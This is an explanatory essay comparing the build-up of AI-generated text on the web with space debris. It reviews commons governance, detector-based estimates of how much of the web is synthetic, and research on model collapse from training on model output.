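# Governing the build-up of AI-written text on the web: what space-debris rules can and cannot teach

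## Background: two shared resources that their users can spoil

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people and companies have put growing amounts of synthetic text, which a language model wrote or substantially edited, on the web. Developers who collect web pages to train a new model therefore also collect some of the output of earlier models.

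Several writers treat this build-up as pollution. Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that synthetic content may end up "polluting" shared online resources. Legal scholars use the word "contaminating" in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology). Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model output. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog of security researchers at the University of Cambridge, one of the researchers who described model collapse compared the build-up to plastic in the oceans and carbon dioxide in the air.

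Debris in Earth orbit is a more exacting comparison. It too is waste in a resource that many parties share, and it may generate more of itself. Space agencies have spent decades writing rules against it and recording who complies. Anyone governing synthetic text could use those rules if the text behaves enough like debris for them to work, but that needs to be tested and may turn out to be false.

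### How web text reaches a model, and how model text reaches the web

During training, a model predicts the next word in a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more probable, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a model that learns how often "president" appears with "Obama" and how often with "Trump". Because the trained model reflects the statistics of its corpus, any kind of text added to the corpus in large amounts can affect what the model later writes.

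Most web text reaches AI developers through a crawler, a program that downloads a page, follows its links to other pages and repeats the process. A crawl is one such sweep or the collection it produces. Aaron Snoswell, of Queensland University of Technology, names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that continually collect web content for training. Developers also draw on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that, as *Synthetic Data Distorts Models* explains, takes regular snapshots of the web. Before training, developers curate the crawled text by removing duplicates, discarding pages they judge poor and giving some sources more weight than others.

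Synthetic text can travel from one model to another through a loop of four links:

1. A model writes a text.
2. Someone publishes it on the web.
3. A crawler collects the page.
4. A developer trains a model on it.

The loop can break at any step. A person who asks a chatbot to draft a letter and then mails it on paper adds nothing to the web. A site owner can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, although Noroozian and colleagues point out that some crawlers give false names. A developer can remove a page when curating training data. Possible remedies also act at different steps. A hidden watermark goes in when the model writes, a charge could apply to publishing, and a filter works just before training.

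### Debris in orbit and Kessler's idea

Most satellites and debris are in low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 km above the Earth. Debris includes dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments from explosions and collisions. It has outnumbered working satellites since the start of the space age, according to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026). The agency's database held 38,955 objects still in orbit in August 2023, mostly larger than 10 cm, according to *Tipping Points of Space Debris in Low Earth Orbit* (Nomura, Rella and colleagues, 2024). That count includes only objects that sensors can track. Better sensors keep adding smaller pieces to the catalogue, and nobody knows which events produced some of them.

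Even small pieces are dangerous, because objects in crossing orbits often collide at more than 10 km per second. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere is the only natural force that removes debris from low orbits. It slows an object until it falls and mostly burns up, which happens within a few years at the lowest altitudes but can take centuries higher up.

In *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), the NASA scientist Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais argued that collisions between satellites would create a growing belt of debris around the Earth. Each collision produces fragments, and each fragment raises the probability of further collisions. Journalists later adopted the name "Kessler syndrome" for this cascade.

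The idea rests on collisions increasing faster than the number of objects in orbit. Every object can hit every other, so doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs and the frequency of collisions. Doubling the number of rocket stages only doubles the number of explosions, so as orbits fill, collisions must eventually overtake the other sources of debris. Kessler (2009), in *The Kessler Syndrome*, reports that the 1978 calculation gave 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year for a catalogue of 3,866 objects. By 2009 the catalogue had more than tripled, to about 13,000, and the expected rate had risen roughly tenfold, to about one collision every eight years.

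The process continues because some fragments are heavy. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, in a longer paper also titled *The Kessler Syndrome*, report that a catastrophic collision leaves 90 to 100 pieces each able to destroy another object as massive as the one that broke up. They base this on ground tests and deliberate collisions in orbit. Most of those pieces never hit anything large before drag brings them down. Whether the cascade grows depends on whether collisions produce such pieces faster than drag removes them, and researchers have calculated thresholds for this growth.

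At the densities of 2009, Kessler and his colleagues expected a significant change in small debris to take decades. Popular accounts often get this timing wrong, but Kessler never meant a chain reaction lasting days or months. The clearest example so far of a collision creating debris came on 10 February 2009, when the working satellite Iridium 33 and the dead Cosmos 2251 collided 790 km up and left more than 2,000 trackable fragments. Nomura and colleagues attribute only about 10% of recorded fragments to collisions, and ESA finds that other kinds of break-up remain the dominant source. The cascade is thus mainly a forecast of what will drive debris in future, though it is based on good physics.

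### Commons, external costs, stocks and flows

A commons is a resource that many parties use and that is hard to keep anyone out of, so damage by one user falls partly on the others. Chow and Weeden (2012), in *An Introduction to Ostrom's Eight Principles for Sustainable Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, class near-Earth orbit as a commons because no one can easily own it and anyone who can build or buy a launch can reach it. The open web also fits the definition, since almost anyone can read it or add to it.

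A satellite takes up room in orbit that another could have used, whereas reading a web page leaves it intact for other readers. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, Hess and Ostrom (2007) observe that most knowledge is like the web page in this respect, and that sharing useful knowledge more widely increases the common good. They list pollution among the typical threats to a knowledge commons, but caution that the problems of forests and fisheries may not carry over. For synthetic text, the concern is therefore more that users will add the wrong things to the web than that they will take too much from it.

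Economists call this problem an external cost, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Suppose removing a dead satellite costs its owner $2 million, while leaving it in orbit causes $10 million of expected damage, spread evenly across a hundred operators, including the owner. The owner's share of the damage is $100,000, so the owner leaves it up, and the operators as a group end up $8 million worse off than if the owner had removed it.

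If synthetic text does harm later models, a website that replaces its writers with a model is in a similar position. The site saves wages, while developers and the people who use their models suffer the harm. The incentive is worse than in orbit, because satellite operators fly through their own debris, whereas most websites train no models and may suffer none of the harm. Chow and Weeden note that China's 2007 anti-satellite test endangered China's satellites along with everyone else's.

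AI developers also impose costs on the websites they crawl. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, traced 65% of its most expensive traffic to crawlers, and Noroozian and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that hosts of free content are subsidising AI companies. These costs come from the volume of pages crawlers read, so removing synthetic text from the web would not reduce them.

Measuring pollution requires separating the stock, the amount present at a given moment, from the flow, the amount that arrives or leaves over a period. In Nomura and colleagues' model of orbit, launches, explosions and collisions add to the stock of debris, while drag and clean-up reduce it. The stock can grow even when the inflow falls. Break-ups added comparatively few fragments in 2025, after adding more than 3,000 in 2024, yet ESA describes the number, mass and area of objects in orbit as rising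 steadily.

For text, the stock is the synthetic share of all pages online and the flow is the synthetic share of newly published ones. Researchers use "prevalence" for either, so two figures that seem to conflict may measure different things. Unlike a count of debris, prevalence is a share, so it can also rise when people write less. In the six months after ChatGPT appeared, activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell 25% relative to forums in Russia and China, where the chatbot was not readily available, according to research that Noroozian and colleagues summarise.

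### Hardin and Ostrom on how commons fare

The best-known account of why commons go wrong is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968). It imagines a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain, while the overgrazing it causes is spread over all of them, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin wrote that pollution is the same problem in reverse, because a polluter's share of the harm from his waste is less than the cost of cleaning it. Since air and water cannot be fenced into private plots as a pasture can, he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

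The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed that ruin was the normal outcome. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations without selling them off or handing control to a central authority. Chow and Weeden list eight features she found in the successful cases. These commons have clear limits on who may use them, and rules that suit the resource and that most users can help to change. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and disputes are cheap to settle. Higher authorities accept the users' right to govern themselves, and large systems nest small units of government inside bigger ones.

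Chow and Weeden consider Hardin's inevitable tragedy "debunked", and they present him as offering a choice between private property and an all-powerful state. That is somewhat unfair to Hardin, who recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He and Ostrom both wanted enforceable rules, but they differed over who can be expected to make them and whether users will do so if left to themselves.

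The evidence from orbit does not settle the dispute. *Elinor Ostrom Goes to Outer Space* criticizes space-law writers before 2009 for declaring debris a tragedy of the commons without showing how the model fits. Chow and Weeden offer Ostrom's features as a checklist but do not apply most of them. The legal position looks unpromising for self-government. According to Nomura and colleagues, a state must register what it launches but has no duty to remove it, and anyone else who wants to remove it needs that state's permission and is liable for damage. But many commercial operators already share tracking data through the Space Data Association, an informal partnership that helps them avoid collisions.

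People writing about the web have drawn on both Ostrom and Hardin. Noroozian and colleagues follow Ostrom in asking for clear boundaries and suitable penalties, but also say that developers' behaviour recalls Hardin's tragedy of the commons. They describe companies that take from volunteers and archives and give little back, which matches Hardin's example of the pasture. That example offers little guidance on synthetic text, for which his passage on pollution is a closer model.

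### Five questions that decide whether a tool transfers

Calling both resources commons explains why their users might spoil them. A regulator needs to know more than that to choose a tool, because each tool depends on particular facts about the pollutant. For instance, a rule that satellites must leave orbit soon after their missions end requires some way for them to come down, an identifiable owner and an authority with power over that owner. Five questions cover the facts that matter most.

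- **Does the pollution multiply without further human choices?** If it does, halting new pollution may come too late, and someone will have to remove part of what is already there. If every new item needs a person to decide something, changing those decisions can stop the growth.
- **Does it clear by itself?** Where a pollutant decays, a steady inflow eventually gives a steady stock, and a rule can aim at how long each item stays. Where it does not, even a small inflow keeps adding to the total.
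- **Can each item be traced to its maker?** Fines, fees and liability all need a name to attach to. Tracing can also work for some items and fail for others, in which case the careful polluters may end up paying while the careless ones stay hidden.
- **Can a user clean a private copy?** Someone who can copy the resource and clean the copy needs no agreement with anyone else. The remaining issues are what the cleaning costs, how well it works and who can afford it. If users can only share the one original, they depend on each other's restraint.
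- **Is there a gate?** A gate is a point that polluters must pass before they can pollute, where an authority can refuse them or set conditions. A launch licence is an example: a government can ask how a satellite will come down before it allows the satellite to go up. Without a gate, an authority has to find polluters after the fact, one at a time.

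## Measuring how much of the web is machine-written

Choosing among those tools starts with knowing how much synthetic text there is and how fast it is building up. Published figures range from 10% to 74% of web pages. In 2022, the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

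The figures differ mainly because researchers count different things. Some measure the machine-written share of all text online, while others measure its share of newly published text. Some sample pages directly, while others take one page from each website, so that a huge site counts no more than a personal blog. One researcher may include any page with a single machine-written paragraph, while another includes only pages that a model mostly wrote. All of them rely on detectors, which make mistakes because they can only estimate from the wording whether a model produced a text.

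### Correcting for detector errors

Developers train some detectors on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, because a model can usually predict another model's output more easily than human writing. A detector's sensitivity is the share of synthetic texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts it leaves alone. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity.

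The flagged pages in a sample are therefore a mixture of synthetic pages that the detector caught and human pages that it flagged by mistake. If p is the true prevalence:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

Solving for p gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction, which they use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

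If a detector with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 10% of pages, the estimated share of synthetic pages, p, is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.70 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.09 / 0.69, which is about 13%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, about 130 would be synthetic. The detector would flag about 91 of those and miss 39. It would also wrongly flag about 9 of the 870 human-written pages, bringing the total to 100 flags.

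When synthetic text is very rare, the same detector's raw count is too high. It would flag 1% of pages on a web with no synthetic text. Once true prevalence passes about 3%, the synthetic pages it misses outnumber the human pages it wrongly flags, so the raw count is too low.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. False positives are fairly easy to measure, because researchers can run a detector on pages from before 2022, when hardly any text was synthetic. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because it requires machine-written texts that resemble those on the web. If the detector in the example caught only 36% of synthetic pages, the same 10% of flags would imply a prevalence of 26%. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports that the detectors it tested on scientific documents caught anywhere from 20% to 98% of the machine-written ones. It also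 found that formatting in some of these test collections reveals which documents are human, such as spacing left over from collecting them, so a detector can score well without being much good at recognising machine prose.

### Estimating the stock

Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the most careful estimate of the stock in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They counted a page as synthetic if a language model had generated or revised its text. Their sample came from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Within each snapshot, they ranked domains (website names such as example.org) by PageRank, a score that is high when many other well-linked sites link to a site. They divided the ranking into six tiers and sampled 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, then picked pages at random within each domain.

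This design over-represents well-linked sites so that there are enough to compare with the rest. The researchers then weighted the results to match each group's actual share of pages. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which left 5.1 million.

They ran a detector called Open Pangram on every page and a perplexity-based one, Binoculars, on pages with English text. They estimated false-positive rates from snapshots taken before 2022. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English web pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. These flags seem to have been errors, because a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, and Open Pangram had flagged neither. On machine-written test texts, Open Pangram caught about 72% of those in English and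 36% of those in other languages. They then used a statistical model in place of the formula above, with error rates that could differ by language and, for false positives, by page length and type of site.

The estimated prevalence of machine-written text in August 2026 was 23.6%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Prevalence had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% in the best-linked tier of sites, which includes Wix, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the least-linked tier, which is largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English. Prevalence on .com sites was 29.5%, about five times the level on .gov and .edu sites.

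The real uncertainty is wider than that 95% interval. A rise in flagged pages can mean that synthetic text has spread or that the detector is wrongly flagging more human text, and the data cannot fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the detector's error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption, including the main one, gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they let specificity keep drifting in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, with prevalence declining towards the end of the series. The estimate also depends mostly on one detector, because Binoculars performed close to chance on web pages. The pattern across tiers is more reliable than the overall level, since prevalence rose steadily from the best-linked sites to the least-linked in all fifteen versions.

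### Why another count of the same archive gives 10%

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published a much lower figure two months earlier. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

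Both teams thus used the same archive and the same detector, on snapshots about a month apart. Language makes the disagreement worse, because Pew's figure covers only English pages, and the matching figure from Visokay and colleagues is 33%, not 24%. Several other differences do help to explain the gap:

- **Correction.** Pew reported the flagged share as it stood. The worked example above uses round numbers close to Pew's case, and it raises 10% to 13%.
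- **Eligible pages.** Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, which removed 42% of everything in the archive. If none of the dropped pages were synthetic, their 24% of eligible pages would be only 14% of all pages.
- **Text examined.** Pew gave the detector all the text on a page, while the other team first stripped out menus and other standard matter. Leaving such matter in could hide a machine-written article among human-written labels.
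- **Cut-off.** Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Pew Research Center counted scores of 0.2 or more, a level it chose so that the results would match those of a commercial detector. That setting flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it was probably stricter on web text than the other team's, and it may have missed more.

Weighting probably has little effect on the headline figures, because a simple random sample already contains each kind of page in proportion, and the weights in the larger study restore those proportions.

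Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they kept every page and skipped the text extraction. That is still above 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained. Someone who needs a single number for the stock could reasonably use a quarter, as long as they state that it covers only pages with a substantial amount of text.

Pew's team also counted words and punctuation, which requires no detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 11.2 in the first half of 2026. Words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "tapestry", became more than twice as common over the same period, but nearly all of that increase came by early 2024. These counts confirm that web writing has changed, but they are a poor measure of how much of it is synthetic, because the patterns in model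 output change and people can pick them up.

### Counting new pages

Newly published pages contain far more machine-written text than the web as a whole. In Bestvater and colleagues' July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a date, and dated pages are not a random selection, so the figure may not hold for undated pages.

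Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one address per site. They took the longest paragraph from each page, discarded those with fewer than 100 words, and ran a commercial detector, Pangram v3, on the rest. By mid-2025 it classed about 35% of new English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew also found 35%, but the match is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure is for dated pages published over more than three and a half years rather than for websites.

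The marketing agency Graphite has published two studies that count AI-written and human-written articles. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025) concluded that AI-written articles had overtaken human-written ones in November 2024. It used a single detector, which wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which averages three detectors and gives figures 3.3 percentage points lower on average.

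The newer study sampled 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It counted an article as synthetic if a model appeared to have written most of it. The synthetic share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two. It then stayed level, at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite suggests that publishers limited their use of synthetic articles because these do poorly in search results.

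All three detectors wrongly flagged less than 2% of old articles and missed, on average, less than 2% of those Graphite generated for the test. With error rates that low, the correction formula barely changes the result. But the generated articles were unedited, and Graphite did not check how often the detectors miss a machine draft that a person has rewritten. The result also applies only to articles, not to product listings, forum threads or company home pages.

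The highest figure, 74%, comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search marketing. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) covers 900,000 English pages, one per domain, that the company's crawler first found in April 2025. The 74% includes every page on which the company's own detector found any AI content. The detector classed only 2.5% of pages as purely AI and 71.7% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

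Counting a page as containing AI text whenever any part of it is flagged magnifies detector errors. For example, a detector that checks a page in twenty passages and wrongly flags 2% of human passages would find some "AI content" on about a third of purely human pages. Law gives no error rates, so the size of this effect in the Ahrefs results is unknown.

The Ahrefs data come close to the other studies under a stricter cut-off that counts only pages where the detector flagged more than 40% of the text. Law divides the mixed pages into bands by how much of each page the detector flagged, but does not make clear whether the percentages are shares of the mixed pages or of all pages. If they are shares of the mixed pages, 28% of all pages exceed the cut-off. If they are shares of all pages, 39% do. Dolezal and colleagues' figure for new websites, 35%, lies between the two.

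### How the stock can climb while the flow stays level

Graphite found a plateau from early 2025, when Visokay and colleagues found the fastest growth. Both can be right, because Graphite measured the flow of new text while Visokay and colleagues measured the accumulated stock.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 16% of pages are synthetic at the start of a year. During the year new pages replace a quarter of the old ones, taken evenly from synthetic and human pages, and half of the new pages are synthetic. At the end of the year the surviving old pages contribute 0.75 × 16, or 12 points, and the new ones contribute 0.25 × 50, or 12.5 points. The stock is now 24.5%, a rise of 8.5 points, although the synthetic share of new pages stayed at 50% throughout. In general:

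yearly change in stock = share of pages replaced × (synthetic share of new pages − synthetic share of old pages)

Two of the numbers resemble measured ones. The growth rate reported by Visokay and colleagues implies a machine-written stock of about 15.5% in August 2025, and Graphite found a plateau at half. The replacement rate of a quarter is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the rate were a tenth, the rise would be only 3.4 percentage points.

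If the flow stayed at 50%, the stock in the example would rise by 6.4 points in the second year and 4.8 in the third, and would level off near 50%. So if Graphite's plateau holds for the whole web, growth in the stock should soon slow. If it doesn't, site owners may be rewriting old pages with AI, or synthetic text may be spreading through kinds of page that Graphite leaves out. There is some reason to suspect the latter, because the two least-linked tiers, which include dog-walking services and roofing contractors, accounted for 79% of the increase in the stock since December 2021.

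Atmospheric drag removes debris from low orbits whatever operators do next. Old web pages also disappear, but human-written pages are lost along with synthetic ones. By the same formula, the synthetic share of the web falls only when new pages have a lower synthetic share than the existing stock. Starting from 24.5%, the overall share would keep rising even if a policy cut the synthetic share of new pages from 50% to 30%.

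### Whether synthetic pages differ from human ones

Prevalence would matter less if synthetic pages were just like the human pages they replace. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common complaints about AI text on their samples of new websites. For each complaint, they chose a measure and checked whether its monthly values correlated with the synthetic share. The p-value in the table is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

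| Complaint | What the researchers measured | Correlation with synthetic share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Errors become more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes falsely cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Articles stop citing sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
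| Pages become longer and emptier | How far a program can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Styles become more alike | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the results for similar ideas and cheerful tone were statistically significant, and both would remain so under a stricter standard that accounts for running six tests. Most Americans in the researchers' survey believed all six complaints, and more believed the one about style than any other.

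A correlation across months is weak evidence of cause, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the synthetic share. A direct comparison of synthetic and human sites is more convincing. Synthetic sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human sites were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high.

To test accuracy, the researchers had a language model extract up to five factual claims from each page, then had 50 people check claims against reliable sources. They found no sign that errors increased as synthetic text spread, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with 33 monthly samples a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to count as significant. The loss of variety is better supported and matters more to developers who train models on web text.

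### Tracing an object to a launch and a text to a model

People who count debris can usually say where each large object came from. CelesTrak's *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)* listed 35,211 objects in Earth orbit on 15 November 2026. It classed 17,422 as active satellites, 2,938 as dead satellites, 2,308 as rocket bodies, 12,534 as debris and nine as unknown. An object normally enters the main catalogue only after analysts link it to a launch. In February 2022, just under 700 well-tracked objects had no known launch, according to *GCAT*, an independent catalogue of artificial objects in space. They made up a few percent of all tracked debris.

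Such tracing is possible because launches are few and hard to hide, and an object's path is regular enough to follow for years. Text cannot be traced this way, because someone can copy a chatbot's answer into a web page without leaving any record of which model wrote it. Pangram v3, the detector that Dolezal and colleagues used, estimates how much of a text is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, but does not identify the model. Law advertises a tool that shows which models a website uses, but gives no figures for its accuracy.

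Detectors that are good enough to estimate the total amount of AI-written text can still be too weak to settle who wrote a single text. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the researchers wrote. Researchers can easily correct for a 1% false-positive rate across a sample of millions, but that correction doesn't help an accused writer prove innocence.

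The orbital catalogue also leaves out fragments too small to track, and the web studies leave out most short posts, apps and pages behind a login, so they reveal little about social media. For the pages the studies do cover, an authority can often find out who runs the site, which could be enough for a rule aimed at publishers. A fee or liability rule aimed at model developers would need evidence of which model wrote the text, which web pages rarely provide at present.

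## Testing whether training on model output does harm

A web that is about a quarter synthetic harms model developers only if training on synthetic text makes their models worse. Researchers test this on a small scale by training a model, using it to write a new corpus, training a second model on that corpus, and repeating the process. Each round is called a generation. Whether the models get worse depends largely on what the researchers do with the old data between generations.

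### The experiment that made the worry famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, the things that appear only rarely in the original data. In late collapse, its output varies much less and bears little resemblance to that data.

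Rare things disappear first because every new corpus is a finite sample. Suppose one sentence in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. When the model writes 1,000 new sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If that happens, neither the next model nor any later one can learn that the disease exists. A topic that takes up a tenth of the corpus has practically no chance of vanishing in one generation. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if this resampling continues long enough, only one item will be left. Real models add further errors, because they may be unable to represent a pattern or may fail to find it during training.

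For their language experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text, in this case Wikipedia articles. This cut the model's perplexity on such text from 115 to 34, which means it became about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the training text and collected the 64 tokens it wrote next. These continuations formed a training set of the same size for the next model. They ran the whole sequence five times.

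Later models trained with none of the original text still learned part of the task but did worse. The paper gives the decline as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", but it is unclear whether those are the scores before and after or the range of the increase. When a random 10% of the original text was mixed in at each generation, performance fell only slightly. Those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

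The output also became strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models generally produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

These results come from fine-tuning a small model, not from pretraining, the much longer first stage in which a model learns from a huge corpus. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording before retraining. But their most important assumption is that developers throw away all or nearly all human text after each generation.

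### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested that assumption by pretraining language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each later model trained either on its predecessor's output alone ("replace") or on the original data plus the output of every earlier model ("accumulate"). Error on unseen stories rose with each generation under replace but stayed level or fell under accumulate. Error under replace rose faster when the models chose more predictable words, which suggests that beam search may have exaggerated the damage in the earlier experiment.

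GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the experiment's "real" data was already synthetic. The results show how far models drift from stories written by other models, and are only indirect evidence of how far they would drift from human writing.

The same team trained image models on photographs of faces. When they added generated images to the old data instead of replacing it, error rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. Keeping the old data can evidently limit average error without preserving every rare feature.

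Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, helps to explain why the two regimes differ so much. Take T examples, each with d input numbers and one output that contains random noise of variance σ². A model estimates the relationship from these examples, then generates new outputs for the same inputs, again with noise. The test error is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the true relationship. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the error after n generations is:

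replace: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds its full noise to the errors it inherits. When data accumulate, the i-th generation supplies only 1/i of the training data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, however many generations follow.

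The table shows this for σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,100, so the first factor is 100/999, or about 0.100. The middle column covers a case Gerstgrasser and colleagues also analyse, in which the dataset grows each time but contains only the latest model's output.

| Generations | Error under replace | Error with a growing but fully synthetic dataset | Error under accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
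| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.52 | 0.164 |

Error under "accumulate" can never exceed 0.165. In the middle column it grows slowly but without limit, so enlarging the dataset does not cap the error unless the old data stays in it. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens such results for regression and bell curves by proving that they hold for almost every run, not only on average.

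Accumulation is closer to what developers do. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) compares published descriptions of the GPT, Llama and Phi models and finds that developers reused earlier sources while adding newer web text.

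Training sets cannot grow forever, though. Vu and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that developers train on a limited-size sample of everything that has accumulated. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that error seems to level off in that case too, but nobody had proved it at the time.

A developer who kept a web crawl from 2021 can train on it again at any time. Satellite operators have no equivalent to this kind of accumulation, because they cannot go back to orbits as they were in 1978.

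### When more data stops helping

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also uses regression but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It finds that when synthetic data makes up even 1% of a training set, enlarging the set can stop improving the model. The theory covers a single round of training in which the synthetic share, p, stays fixed while the dataset grows. It also assumes that the relationship between inputs and outputs is different in synthetic data than in real data, so the synthetic data's errors are systematic and do not average out.

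With real data alone, error would keep falling as the dataset grew. With a mixture, it falls to a floor. In the simplest case:

floor ≈ p² × error of a model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone

The reason is that the fitted relationship ends up a fraction p of the way from the true one to the synthetic one, and the test measures error as the square of that distance. With more data, the model settles more closely on this wrong relationship. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the error floor but does not remove it unless their weight shrinks towards zero.

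Under the same formula, the floor at 1% synthetic data is a ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic data. At 24%, the prevalence that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web, it is about 6%. These figures suggest that "collapse" at 1% could be too small for anyone to notice, but they come from linear regression and are not forecasts for language models.

Dohmatob and colleagues' theory also predicts that synthetic data harms larger models more than smaller ones when it differs greatly from real data. This can reverse once a model has more parameters than there are training examples. The team reports that experiments with GPT-2 models support the theory, although the training data was again a set of model-written stories.

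The two regression results are compatible. In the worked example, a model trained on the 11,000 examples accumulated over ten generations has an error of 0.155. If all 11,000 had been real, the error would have been 0.009. The original 1,100 real examples alone gave 0.100, so a developer would have done better to leave out the synthetic ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say this avoids collapse because the error stays bounded, but it is collapse by Dohmatob and colleagues' standard because more data did not help.

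### Eight meanings of one term

Schaeffer and colleagues found disagreements of this kind throughout the field, counting eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three define it by average error: the error rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four define it by the model's output: variety shrinks towards nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or material appears that the original data could not have contained. The last defines it as a change in how much extra data helps.

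People can look at the same graph and disagree about whether it shows collapse. In an experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers reported collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because error had stopped rising.

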